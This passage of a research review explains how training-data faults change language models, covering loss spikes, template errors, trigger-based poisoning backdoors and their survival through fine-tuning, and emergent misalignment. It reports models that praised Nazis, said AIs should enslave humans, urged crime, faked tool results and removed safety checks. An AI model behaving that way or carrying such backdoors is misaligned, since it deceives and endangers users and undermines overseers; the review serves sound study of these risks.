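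Memorising a heavily repeated passage may also crowd out more useful patterns, especially in a small model, because the weights that store the passage are also needed for everything else. Light duplication seems harmless, however. In the pretraining of Mellum 2, duplicates at about the same place in each of 16 data files caused 16 brief dips in the loss per training phase. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the dips had no measurable effect on training.

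Copied text can mislead the developer even when it doesn't harm the model. The Rufus-Air team found 68 matches between benchmark problems and their training examples, mostly involving problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. A model that has memorised a problem can score well on it without being able to solve a new one.

### Repeated sequences and loss spikes

Repetition within a single document can disturb training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a paper on the OLMo 2 family of open models, reports that the loss often jumped suddenly during the training of OLMo 2's predecessor, and that a jump in the size of the gradients often came first. The batches where this happened frequently contained long runs of the same short sequence.

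They responded by removing every document in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 or more times. During training, they also excluded any remaining repeated sequences from the loss. Gradient spikes became rarer but didn't stop.

It is hard to attribute the spikes to repeated text alone. The OLMo 2 developers found that the same sequence could cause a spike in a large model but not in a small one, or in one ordering of the data but not after a reshuffle. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), by the developers of the Chinese model family Ling, attributes spikes to an interaction between the data and the state of the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes of the weights. When the Ling developers' program detects a spike, it skips that update and puts the same data back into later batches at random, which would make little sense if the data were always harmful.

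According to the Ling developers, a spike that lasts a few steps has minimal effect on the finished model, while a longer one can lower benchmark results to nearly the level of random guessing.

Repeated text can cause spikes even though it is easy to predict. One possible reason is that the gradients from different tokens partly cancel in varied text, but in a long run of one token they point in much the same direction and add up. None of these three reports tests that idea. It would fit the two spikes that the Mellum 2 developers traced to text with very little variety, such as a single token filling the model's whole context. It would also fit the finding that random noise makes training diverge most often when the noise contains only five distinct tokens.

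### Missing end markers and mismatched templates

Fine-tuning data can also be formatted incorrectly. A chat template is the fixed layout that turns a conversation into a single string of text. It places marker tokens around each turn, including one that ends the answer. The program that runs the model stops when the model writes this end marker, and without it the model keeps writing.

The effect of leaving out the end marker depends on what follows the answer in the training data. If nothing follows, the model has no next token to predict, so the example teaches it nothing about stopping. A model that has already had instruction training would probably still stop at the end of its answers, but a model fresh from pretraining hasn't learned to do this.

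A missing end marker does more damage when developers pack several examples into one long sequence to save computation, as the Rufus-Air team did. The next example then starts straight after the answer, so the model can learn to continue past its own answer into another example. Suppose 10% of the packed examples lack the marker and nothing else distinguishes them. Training tends to reproduce the proportions in the data, so with ordinary sampling the model would move towards running on after about one answer in ten. At temperature 0 it would almost never run on, so a developer who tested only at that setting could miss the fault.

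A template can also be correct in training but missing in use. According to the documentation for OpenAI's *gpt-oss* models, the Transformers software library applies the required format automatically if the developer uses its chat template. A developer who calls the library's basic text-generation function directly has to apply the format manually. If they forget, the prompt will be formatted differently from the training conversations, and the model's answers may get worse even though neither the data nor the weights have changed.

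Some template faults are invisible to a person reading the prompt. Land and Bartolo found that the software for two model families, Gemma and Yi, split certain special tokens for web tags into ordinary pieces, so the models never received the single tokens their designers intended. Gemma's developers released a fix.

Land and Bartolo also note that many vocabularies contain spare special tokens, which developers leave untrained so that others can use them in fine-tuning. A spare token used as an end marker starts with the same weakness as a glitch token. Fine-tuning has to overcome this weakness, which may be harder with LoRA if the token vectors stay fixed.

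### The number of planted documents and their share

The damage so far has been accidental, but an attacker can make a model produce gibberish much more efficiently by planting documents that tie it to a trigger. Researchers used to describe such attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controls. If an attack depends on that share, a larger corpus offers more protection because the attacker needs more documents to reach the same percentage, but it offers little if the attack depends on the number of documents.

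Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter (a parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in a model), so larger models got proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a fixed trigger phrase, and trained each combination of model size and document count with three random seeds.

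With 250 planted documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text without it, but with 100 the attack failed. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Dividing that total by the number of tokens in each corpus gives the planted documents' share of the corpus.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | One planted token in |
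|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

The planted documents' share of the training data is about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, yet the attack worked about equally well. Souly and colleagues measured the attack's effect by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss and is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success, and the rises exceeded 200.

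The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Clean data have so little effect here because they don't contain the trigger. Training pushes the probability of an answer towards its share of the examples with the same context. If only the planted documents contain the trigger phrase, gibberish always follows it, whether the corpus has 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. The attacker needs only enough examples to move the model towards that pattern. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when each poisoned batch contained a higher density of them. They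 suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on the poisoned data.

The number of poisoned examples needed varies. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Wan and colleagues needed as few as 100 poisoned instruction examples to make T5, an older Google model, treat chosen phrases as negative. Other behaviours may need many more. They also cite a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues, which concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoned data. The two results are compatible if the extra clean text slightly dilutes the poison in a large model and faster learning makes up for it.

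This supports the premise that clean data don't cancel the damage, at least for behaviour that depends on a trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026) that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor.

### Whether later clean training removes the fault

Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They taught other models to switch from English to German at a trigger, then continued pretraining some of them on clean text. The behaviour slowly weakened over at least 1,700 further steps. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data, but they tested only three mixtures, too few to infer a rule from.

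Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% came from planted documents. These documents were meant to make the models issue a harmful command when a trigger appeared. The researchers then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out commands on a computer, through supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning.

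The backdoor survived all three stages. With a trigger made of ordinary text that can occur in a user's request, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after the final stage. The rate was low before fine-tuning because the pretrained model had not yet learned the chat format. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore made the backdoor's effect appear.

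Counting the attack as successful if any of 32 tries works makes it look more reliable than it is on a single try. If every prompt had the same chance of success on each try, a 92.7% success rate over 32 tries would mean about 8% per try. The true average could be higher, since the attack may work almost every time on some prompts, but it can't be lower. An attacker may not mind a low rate, because a widely used agent receives many prompts.

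Larger models were much more susceptible. On the same measure, the rate was 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for the one with 4 billion. All three models trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, so neither the amount of poison nor its share of the training text can explain the difference. It is unclear whether the trend continues in much larger models.

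The attack was far weaker with a rare string as the trigger. The largest model averaged 10.5% over three seeds, although a single seed gave 20.0%. When Hu and colleagues cut the planted text to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the rate was 1.4% in a single run. Those documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents in the gibberish experiment. A small amount of planted text that reliably produces gibberish right after pretraining may therefore only slightly affect a more complex behaviour that has to survive later training.

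Ordinary evaluation would not have caught the fault. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their general test scores matched those of clean models.

Later training can also make a dormant fault much worse. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach two models to consult an outside tool that the attacker controlled. They did so in at most 0.2% of cases after fine-tuning, but clean reinforcement learning raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on the kinds of prompt used in training, and to between 13% and 30% on others. The tool could return correct answers, so consulting it earned more reward than the models' own attempts. This mechanism would not amplify a planted habit that earned no extra reward.

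### Accidental faults without a trigger

The planted documents worked because the trigger and the unwanted text always occurred together. Like random tokens, web pages garbled in different ways have no such pattern, so none of this means that 250 accidentally damaged documents would spoil a model.

In the pretraining runs with 5% random tokens, the loss on clean text barely rose, although 5% is about 30,000 times the 250 planted documents' share of the largest corpus. The two experiments measured different things. Random noise slightly lowers quality on all text, while a backdoor leaves quality almost unchanged until the trigger appears.

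The share of bad data is the more natural measure for that general loss of quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) defines the damage as Δ(ε) = P(poisoned)/P(clean) − 1, where ε is the share of corrupted tokens and each P is a model's perplexity on clean text. If perplexity rises from 10 to 10.5, the damage is 0.05. How quickly the damage grows with ε depends on the model and how long it has trained, so a percentage that was safe in one training run may not be safe in another.

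An accident can still have the same effect as a planted trigger. Suppose a scanning program stamps the same header on every page and garbles the text below it. A few hundred of these pages might teach a model to write garbled text whenever the header appears in a prompt. The damage would probably be limited to such prompts, since the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned mostly behaved normally even when a prompt contained a phrase resembling the trigger. If the dataset also contains many pages with clean text below that header, they would counteract the fault by showing the model what should follow the header. The effect would then depend on the share of bad pages among those with the header, not in the whole dataset.

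## Wrong answers in one field that change behaviour in others

The planted documents changed what a model wrote only when a prompt contained their trigger. Wrong answers in a fine-tuning set can have a much wider effect without a trigger. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may suggest poisoned muffins to a user who complains about her husband. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and it is the main evidence for the premise that damage spreads beyond the subject it came from.

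Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, define emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that results from fine-tuning and meets three conditions: the prompts are outside the field of the training data, the harmful content of the answers is also outside that field, and the change is not just a loss of ability. A model that gives bad medical advice after training on bad medical advice doesn't qualify, because it has only learned what was in the data.

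Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusals. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning can weaken that training. A model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests, while an emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to innocent questions.

| Change after fine-tuning | Example of a prompt | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy | What is the boiling point of ethanol? | A wrong number |
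| Lost refusals | How do I build a bomb? | Instructions |
| Emergent misalignment | I'm bored. | A suggestion to take expired medication |

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues, led from the nonprofit Truthful AI in Berkeley, found the effect by accident. They reported it in February 2025 and published an extended version in *Nature* in January 2026. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the experiment. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. Each paired a simple programming request, such as writing a function that copies a file, with code that contained a security flaw but was not labelled as insecure.

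The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also praised Nazis and said that AIs should enslave humans. When the researchers asked about its wishes, it said it wanted humans who were dangerous to it to die. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while GPT-4o without this training almost never did.

In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans, the head of Truthful AI, reports three comparisons that helped narrow down the cause. Training on secure code produced no misalignment, and training on insecure code produced essentially none if the user had asked for insecure code and given a reason, such as teaching. A jailbroken model, fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, showed a very different pattern of answers from the insecure-code model, which still refused most harmful requests, including one for a napalm recipe.

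The teaching version is the most informative because only the prompts changed. The model seems to have become malicious because the assistant in the training examples slipped the flaw into an answer for someone who didn't know about it. Flawed code alone did not have this effect.

Misalignment also depended on the variety of the data and on the model. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment. GPT-3.5 Turbo had lower rates than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the prompt asked for code. Evans reports substantially higher rates for the more capable GPT-4.1. Misalignment rose gradually during training, along with the tendency to write insecure code, and the difference from the secure-code model appeared early.

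The team got a similar result without code or prose. They instructed a model to be evil and had it produce lists of numbers, then fine-tuned another model on the lists without those instructions. The lists contained many numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The new model gave misaligned answers when the test questions resembled the training prompts in format.

### Bad advice in eight fields

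Insecure code might have been a special case, since programmers discuss it alongside hacking and other crimes. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether it was by fine-tuning GPT-4o on advice about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o generated 6,000 questions for each field, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. An obviously wrong answer might tell people never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong answers contained more technical detail and were harder to spot.

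An LLM judge then graded the fine-tuned models' answers to 44 prompts on other matters. It counted answers as misaligned if they showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong advice caused misalignment whichever field the advice came from, and training on correct advice caused none. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a user who needs money quickly and asks for ten ideas. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning suggested freelance work first. The first suggestions from the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice were robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

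Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Ouyang and colleagues found the opposite within the field of the training data. Both results can be true because a subtly wrong answer can contain much correct medicine and still come from an adviser who misleads people. The grading may also explain part of the difference, since models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd answers, which Wang and colleagues classed as incoherent rather than misaligned.

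Reinforcement learning also produced the effect. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, using a grader that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate answers about health, law or cars. The model became misaligned in many of these runs, even though it received only scores for its own answers. A score carries far less information than a page of text, so they suggest that training drew on something the model already contained.

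In its written reasoning, the original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT. After training that rewarded bad answers, it sometimes took on another role in its reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona".

### How bad advice can strengthen a bad character

Wang and colleagues begin their explanation with pretraining. Novels, news reports, forum arguments and satire contain many people who lie, give reckless advice or mean harm. A model has to predict what such people say next, so it learns what their behaviour has in common. It also learns how helpful experts write, and later training makes that its usual way of writing.

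Fine-tuning then trains the model on thousands of bad answers. A helpful expert would rarely give such answers, so the model's loss on them is high at first. Answering more like a reckless character lowers the loss on all of them at once.

A simplified calculation shows why other subjects change as well. Suppose the model writes as a reckless character with weight w and as a careful one with weight 1 − w. The probability of bad advice is then

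P(bad) = (1 − w) × P(bad | careful) + w × P(bad | reckless).

Suppose the careful character gives bad advice 1% of the time and the reckless one 80% of the time. When w, the weight on the reckless character, is 0.01, P(bad) is about 1.8% and the loss on a bad answer is 4.0. Raising w to 0.5 increases P(bad) to 40.5% and cuts the loss to 0.9. Now suppose the reckless character also recommends crime to 30% of people who need money, while the careful one never does. The same change in w raises the rate of such advice from 0.3% to 15%, although no training example mentioned crime.

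The calculation also accounts for the version of the insecure-code data in which the user asks for flawed code for a class. The careful character will supply that code about as readily as the reckless one, so raising w would hardly lower the loss, and training should barely raise it.

Wang and colleagues found something comparable to a cast of characters with weights, though a network doesn't literally contain one. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into features. Each feature is a direction in that activity and often matches a recognisable concept. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features and analysed the activity in GPT-4o's middle layer.

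The researchers compared the activity of every feature on the test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activity at every token. Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment.

The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable people in the pretraining text, such as Second World War fighter pilots joking about the civilians they had shot at. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned without any fine-tuning. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models almost eliminated misalignment in the one trained on insecure code, but reduced it less in the one trained on bad legal advice. Several of the other nine features were related to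 sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

This is good evidence that the toxic persona feature can cause misaligned answers. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning causes misalignment mainly through that feature, since subtracting it left some models partly misaligned. Steering can also make answers incoherent, and the researchers had to limit its strength to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%.

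Training on bad advice also weakens features of the helpful assistant. In OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Dupré la Tour examined the features whose activity had fallen most. The one that fell furthest is normally most active where the assistant's answer begins. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. However, many of the features that could repair a misaligned model did little to misalign a normal one when suppressed. Dupré la Tour concludes that such features protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona drives it.

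Fine-tuning might instead make a model forget its safety training, though this can't explain the whole effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, consider forgetting a possible part of the cause and describe the persona account as perhaps more correlational than mechanistic. But Wang and colleagues used bad advice to fine-tune a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. Evans also reports the effect in base models, which have had no safety training.

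### Why the general lesson is easier to learn

A model could lower its loss just as well by learning to give bad advice only about cars. In the calculation above, the careful character's rate of bad car advice would rise from 1% to 80%, and its advice about money would stay the same. The training data contain only car questions, so they don't favour either solution.

Evans points out that every example supports general malice. That explains why a model may learn it, but not why models learn it so regularly.

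Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared the general and narrow solutions. They found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets ended up with the same internal direction for general misalignment. A model can also learn a direction for the narrow solution if the developer adds a penalty that discourages changes where the developer wants none. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

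The general solution had the lower loss. Small disturbances to the model also damaged it less, and it had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. The general solution therefore seems to use a distinction that pretraining has already made important. A rule such as "be harmful, but only about cars" needs an exception that is rarely useful for predicting ordinary text.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution without adding a penalty. They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice and varied the schedule that sets the size of the training steps. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss. They tried only a few kinds of schedule, but the result suggests that developers are unlikely to find the narrow solution by chance.

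The researchers also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions for the training prompts and unrelated test prompts. The shifts tended to be more alike when the model already represented the two kinds of prompt similarly. This may be why the damage is uneven. In one set of results, average harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100, depending on the question.

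### How much bad data it takes, and how little good data repairs it

These training sets contained only bad answers, which is rare in practice. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed correct and incorrect examples while keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure.

That is 1,500 wrong health answers among 4,500 correct ones, or 4,500 insecure programs among 1,500 secure ones. At 5% bad data, the misalignment score was still zero in both cases, though the toxic persona feature was already more active. Clean data can therefore keep this kind of damage below the level a test detects, but it largely failed to do so against planted triggers. The likely reason is that good and bad answers here follow the same kind of prompt, so every good answer trains the model away from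 the reckless character.

The thresholds are not safety limits. The total number of examples was fixed, so the number of bad examples rose with their share, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The share alone probably doesn't determine how much misalignment results, because 500 different insecure programs with no secure ones mixed in caused little misalignment in the original experiment. A much larger dataset with 5% wrong answers could contain more bad examples than any of these mixtures did.

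A test limited to the field of the training data might miss this damage. Ouyang and colleagues found no poor or dangerous health answers at temperature 0 after fine-tuning on health data that were 25% obviously incorrect. Under the persona account, the harm need not appear first in the field that caused it.

Wang and colleagues needed far less data to remove the misalignment than to cause it. They had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 insecure programs. When they fine-tuned the resulting model on secure programs, its misalignment score fell to practically zero after 120 examples. Fine-tuning the same model on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving a score of 0.5% after 35 training steps of four examples each.

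The persona account predicts something like this. If the damage comes mostly from a shift towards one character, a little evidence for the other can reverse it, even when the evidence is from another field.

Despite its good scores, the model was not back to its original state. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to their starting level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Data from another field seem to have stopped the fault from spreading without fully undoing what the model had learned about code.

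### Sharing a task matters more than sharing a field

Most of these experiments vary the subject but always ask for advice. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, varied the task as well, combining three fields (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They wrote harmful and harmless answers for all twelve combinations, each of which had 4,100 training prompts. They then fine-tuned a separate model on each harmful set and tested it on all twelve combinations.

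Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts that shared the training data's task than to prompts that shared its field. For instance, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring would tend to be more harmful in financial tutoring than in medical critique. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. The main results come from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and results from smaller Llama and OLMo models supported them.

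Some tasks may leave less room for harm than others. It's hard, for example, to summarise a passage of mathematics in a way that is both coherent and dangerous. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room for harm each prompt left, and prompts with more room had higher rates of misalignment. This can't fully explain the pattern, because the most harmful answers to a given set of test prompts usually came from the models trained on the same task, and the room for harm in those prompts was the same for every model.

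The researchers confirmed the pattern in an artificial language, where they could set the similarity of tasks and fields exactly. A small model learned to answer sequences of made-up symbols in one of two ways, one of which was arbitrarily labelled misaligned. They then trained it to give misaligned answers for one task in one field. The change carried over well to the same task in other fields and poorly to other tasks, even in similar fields. It also spread further for tasks that the model had mastered. That correlation rests on only six tasks, but it would make sense if a well-learned task uses the same computation in every field.

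Source labels are therefore a poor guide to how far a fault in mixed data can spread. Bad medical advice in the training data may harm a model's legal advice more than its summaries of medical papers. Repair was less selective, as harmless answers from most of the twelve combinations brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it.

### Doubts about the measurements

Most studies of emergent misalignment use the same scoring method. A language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues and colleagues note that the resulting rates depend on the judge, the cut-offs and the questions (some studies use fewer than ten). The drop from 20% to 5.9% in the original experiment came entirely from using more questions.

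Model judges can agree well with people. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), people checked the labels that Claude Opus 4.8 had given to 320 answers. The model had caught 85% of the misaligned answers and wrongly flagged about 1% of the others, so the misalignment rates based on its labels were more likely too low than too high. However, these answers came from models that had seen harmful examples in the prompt rather than during fine-tuning. Other judges may also do worse.

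Domingues and colleagues built a broader test, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination. They tested eight open models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, leaving out test items from the same field as the training data. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers. Those models showed almost no misalignment, so neither the test questions nor fine-tuning in general can explain the effect. However, each model had only one run per dataset.

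Wang and colleagues also found that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 solutions that cheated on programming tests. The fine-tuned model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it had become more likely to claim results from tools it couldn't use and to remove safety checks that stood in the way of a goal.

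The low rate of malicious answers is a fair objection to the insecure-code experiment, but not to the later ones. Quanta Magazine reports that models trained on bad medical or financial advice gave malicious answers 40% of the time, and were more coherent than the models trained on insecure code.

The evidence that emergent misalignment can be repaired quickly is less secure. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They reproduced emergent misalignment, and at first about 40 safe examples seemed to reverse it and to protect the model from the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again.

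Rao and colleagues used one model and eight test questions, so their work doesn't overturn the other repair results. Askin and colleagues found that repair worked with data from four different tasks, which would be surprising if only length mattered. But a difference in length or style could still make repair seem to need fewer examples than it does, so the 120-example result should be checked for this too.

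A more practical doubt is whether this happens by accident. Researchers had language models write most of the bad answers, and nearly every answer in a set was bad. In the Science Media Centre's *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI*, Paul Röttger of the University of Oxford calls the *Nature* study's method sound but expects accidental emergent misalignment to be rare, because harmless training data almost never caused it in that study. In Wang and colleagues' tests on human-written data, some of it faulty, models that still wrote coherently showed less than 1% misalignment.

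Zhang and colleagues got a different result with chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. They trained some models on the most downvoted answers and others on the most upvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment on other subjects, as one would expect if bad answers cause the problem, but the upvoted answers caused some too.

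## Harmless but unusual data

Harmless data has changed models in stranger ways than the upvoted chemistry answers did. ChatGPT began mentioning goblins often, and a model trained on old bird names began to answer as if it were the 19th century. Models trained on lists of numbers have come to name a particular animal as their favourite.

### The goblin habit in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's chatbot came to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often in its metaphors. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, so OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look alarming at the time.

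The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation traced most of it to "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy came with an instruction to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward unaffected by these words would do so in about half.

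That explains the goblins in Nerdy responses, but not the ones elsewhere, because OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. But during training, goblin mentions without the instruction rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. The habit could spread this way and still be far more common in Nerdy responses. For example, if the Nerdy rate doubled from 78 to 156 mentions per 10,000 responses, the rate elsewhere might double from one to two.

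If training raised the score of "goblin" by the same amount everywhere, one would expect equal proportions. Adding c to the score of a low-probability word multiplies its probability by about e^c, whatever that probability was. This explanation, which OpenAI doesn't offer, would account for the pattern without any special link between the Nerdy instruction and other prompts.

The habit could also spread through later training, because OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. When the company searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The next model could learn the habit from this unusual text even if it never received the faulty reward that started it.

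OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy instruction. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, to avoid goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. According to a Chinese news article of July 2026, *一夜之间，GPT-5.6来了，Codex没了，Claude急了*, an OpenAI researcher announced that the problem was fixed in GPT-5.6, which would mention goblins only where they were cute or appropriate.

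This account is persuasive, although it comes from OpenAI and doesn't include a comparison with a model trained without the reward. The evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy training is that the two rates rose together. The case also shows that ordinary evaluation can easily miss a harmless fault. No test score fell and no training measure jumped, so OpenAI learned of the goblin habit from users and employees.

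### Old bird names and a 19th-century character

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a small set of bird names. Each example asked for a species of bird, and the answer was one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since fallen out of use, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk" (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, *Homeopathic Learning*, 2026). The names were harmless and correct at the time.

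The fine-tuned model adopted a 19th-century persona on subjects unrelated to birds. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention, according to the paper's abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026). Training on merely old-fashioned answers had therefore led the model to make factual errors.

This result fits well with the account of emergent misalignment as a shift between characters. A naturalist of the 1830s would use these names all the time, while a modern assistant would almost never use them. As with the bad advice about cars, nothing in the training data favoured the narrower solution, which here was to use old names for birds and modern language for everything else.

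Betley and colleagues report a much weaker effect in open models. Clarke and colleagues found the same in two of them, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it, after training them on 600 requests that all began with the name Michael and had archaic answers. At most 10% of the models' answers to general questions from "Michael" showed a 19th-century persona. With 5,000 such training requests, the rate was at most 4.9%, but it rose above 70% when the researchers added many examples with other names and modern answers. Nobody has established why GPT-4.1 changed so much more. It differs from the open models in its pretraining data, and it may also be larger or have been fine-tuned by a different method.

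Every answer in the original bird-name data was archaic. The result therefore doesn't imply that one page of an 1850 medical treatise, mixed in with thousands of modern examples, would make a medical model give Victorian answers.

Betley and colleagues also showed that individually harmless facts can be harmful in combination. They wrote 90 questions and answers about personal details that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single answer was harmful or identified him, but a model fine-tuned on all 90 adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. This is an extreme case of a group anomaly, and a filter that judged each answer separately would have no reason to remove any of them. Because the researchers chose the facts for this purpose, the experiment provides little evidence of how often such a set would arise by accident.

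### A favourite animal learned from numbers

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through training data that has no visible connection with the trait, unlike old bird names, which are visibly connected with the 19th century. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment.

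In one experiment, researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any answer that refers to its love of owls. Then they fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists without telling it anything about owls. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it chooses the owl more often than it did before fine-tuning.

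The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and the student start from the same model. To see why, suppose the instruction to love owls causes a change inside the teacher that makes "owl" a more likely answer to questions about animals. Because the teacher uses the same weights to generate numbers, this change also happens to raise the probability that the next number begins with a 7, from 10% to 11%.

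The student initially gives numbers beginning with 7 a probability of 10%, but they make up 11% of the lists. Training therefore gives the score for these numbers an average upward push of 0.01. One way for the student to raise that score is to change the same parameter that slightly increases its preference for owls. In a different model, the changes that favour numbers beginning with 7 may not affect its preference for owls.

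*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) derives this more exactly for a simplified case. The teacher is an ordinary model with a small vector Δ added to its internal activity, which gives it the trait. The student's weights stay fixed, and it has to learn its own vector from the teacher's numbers.

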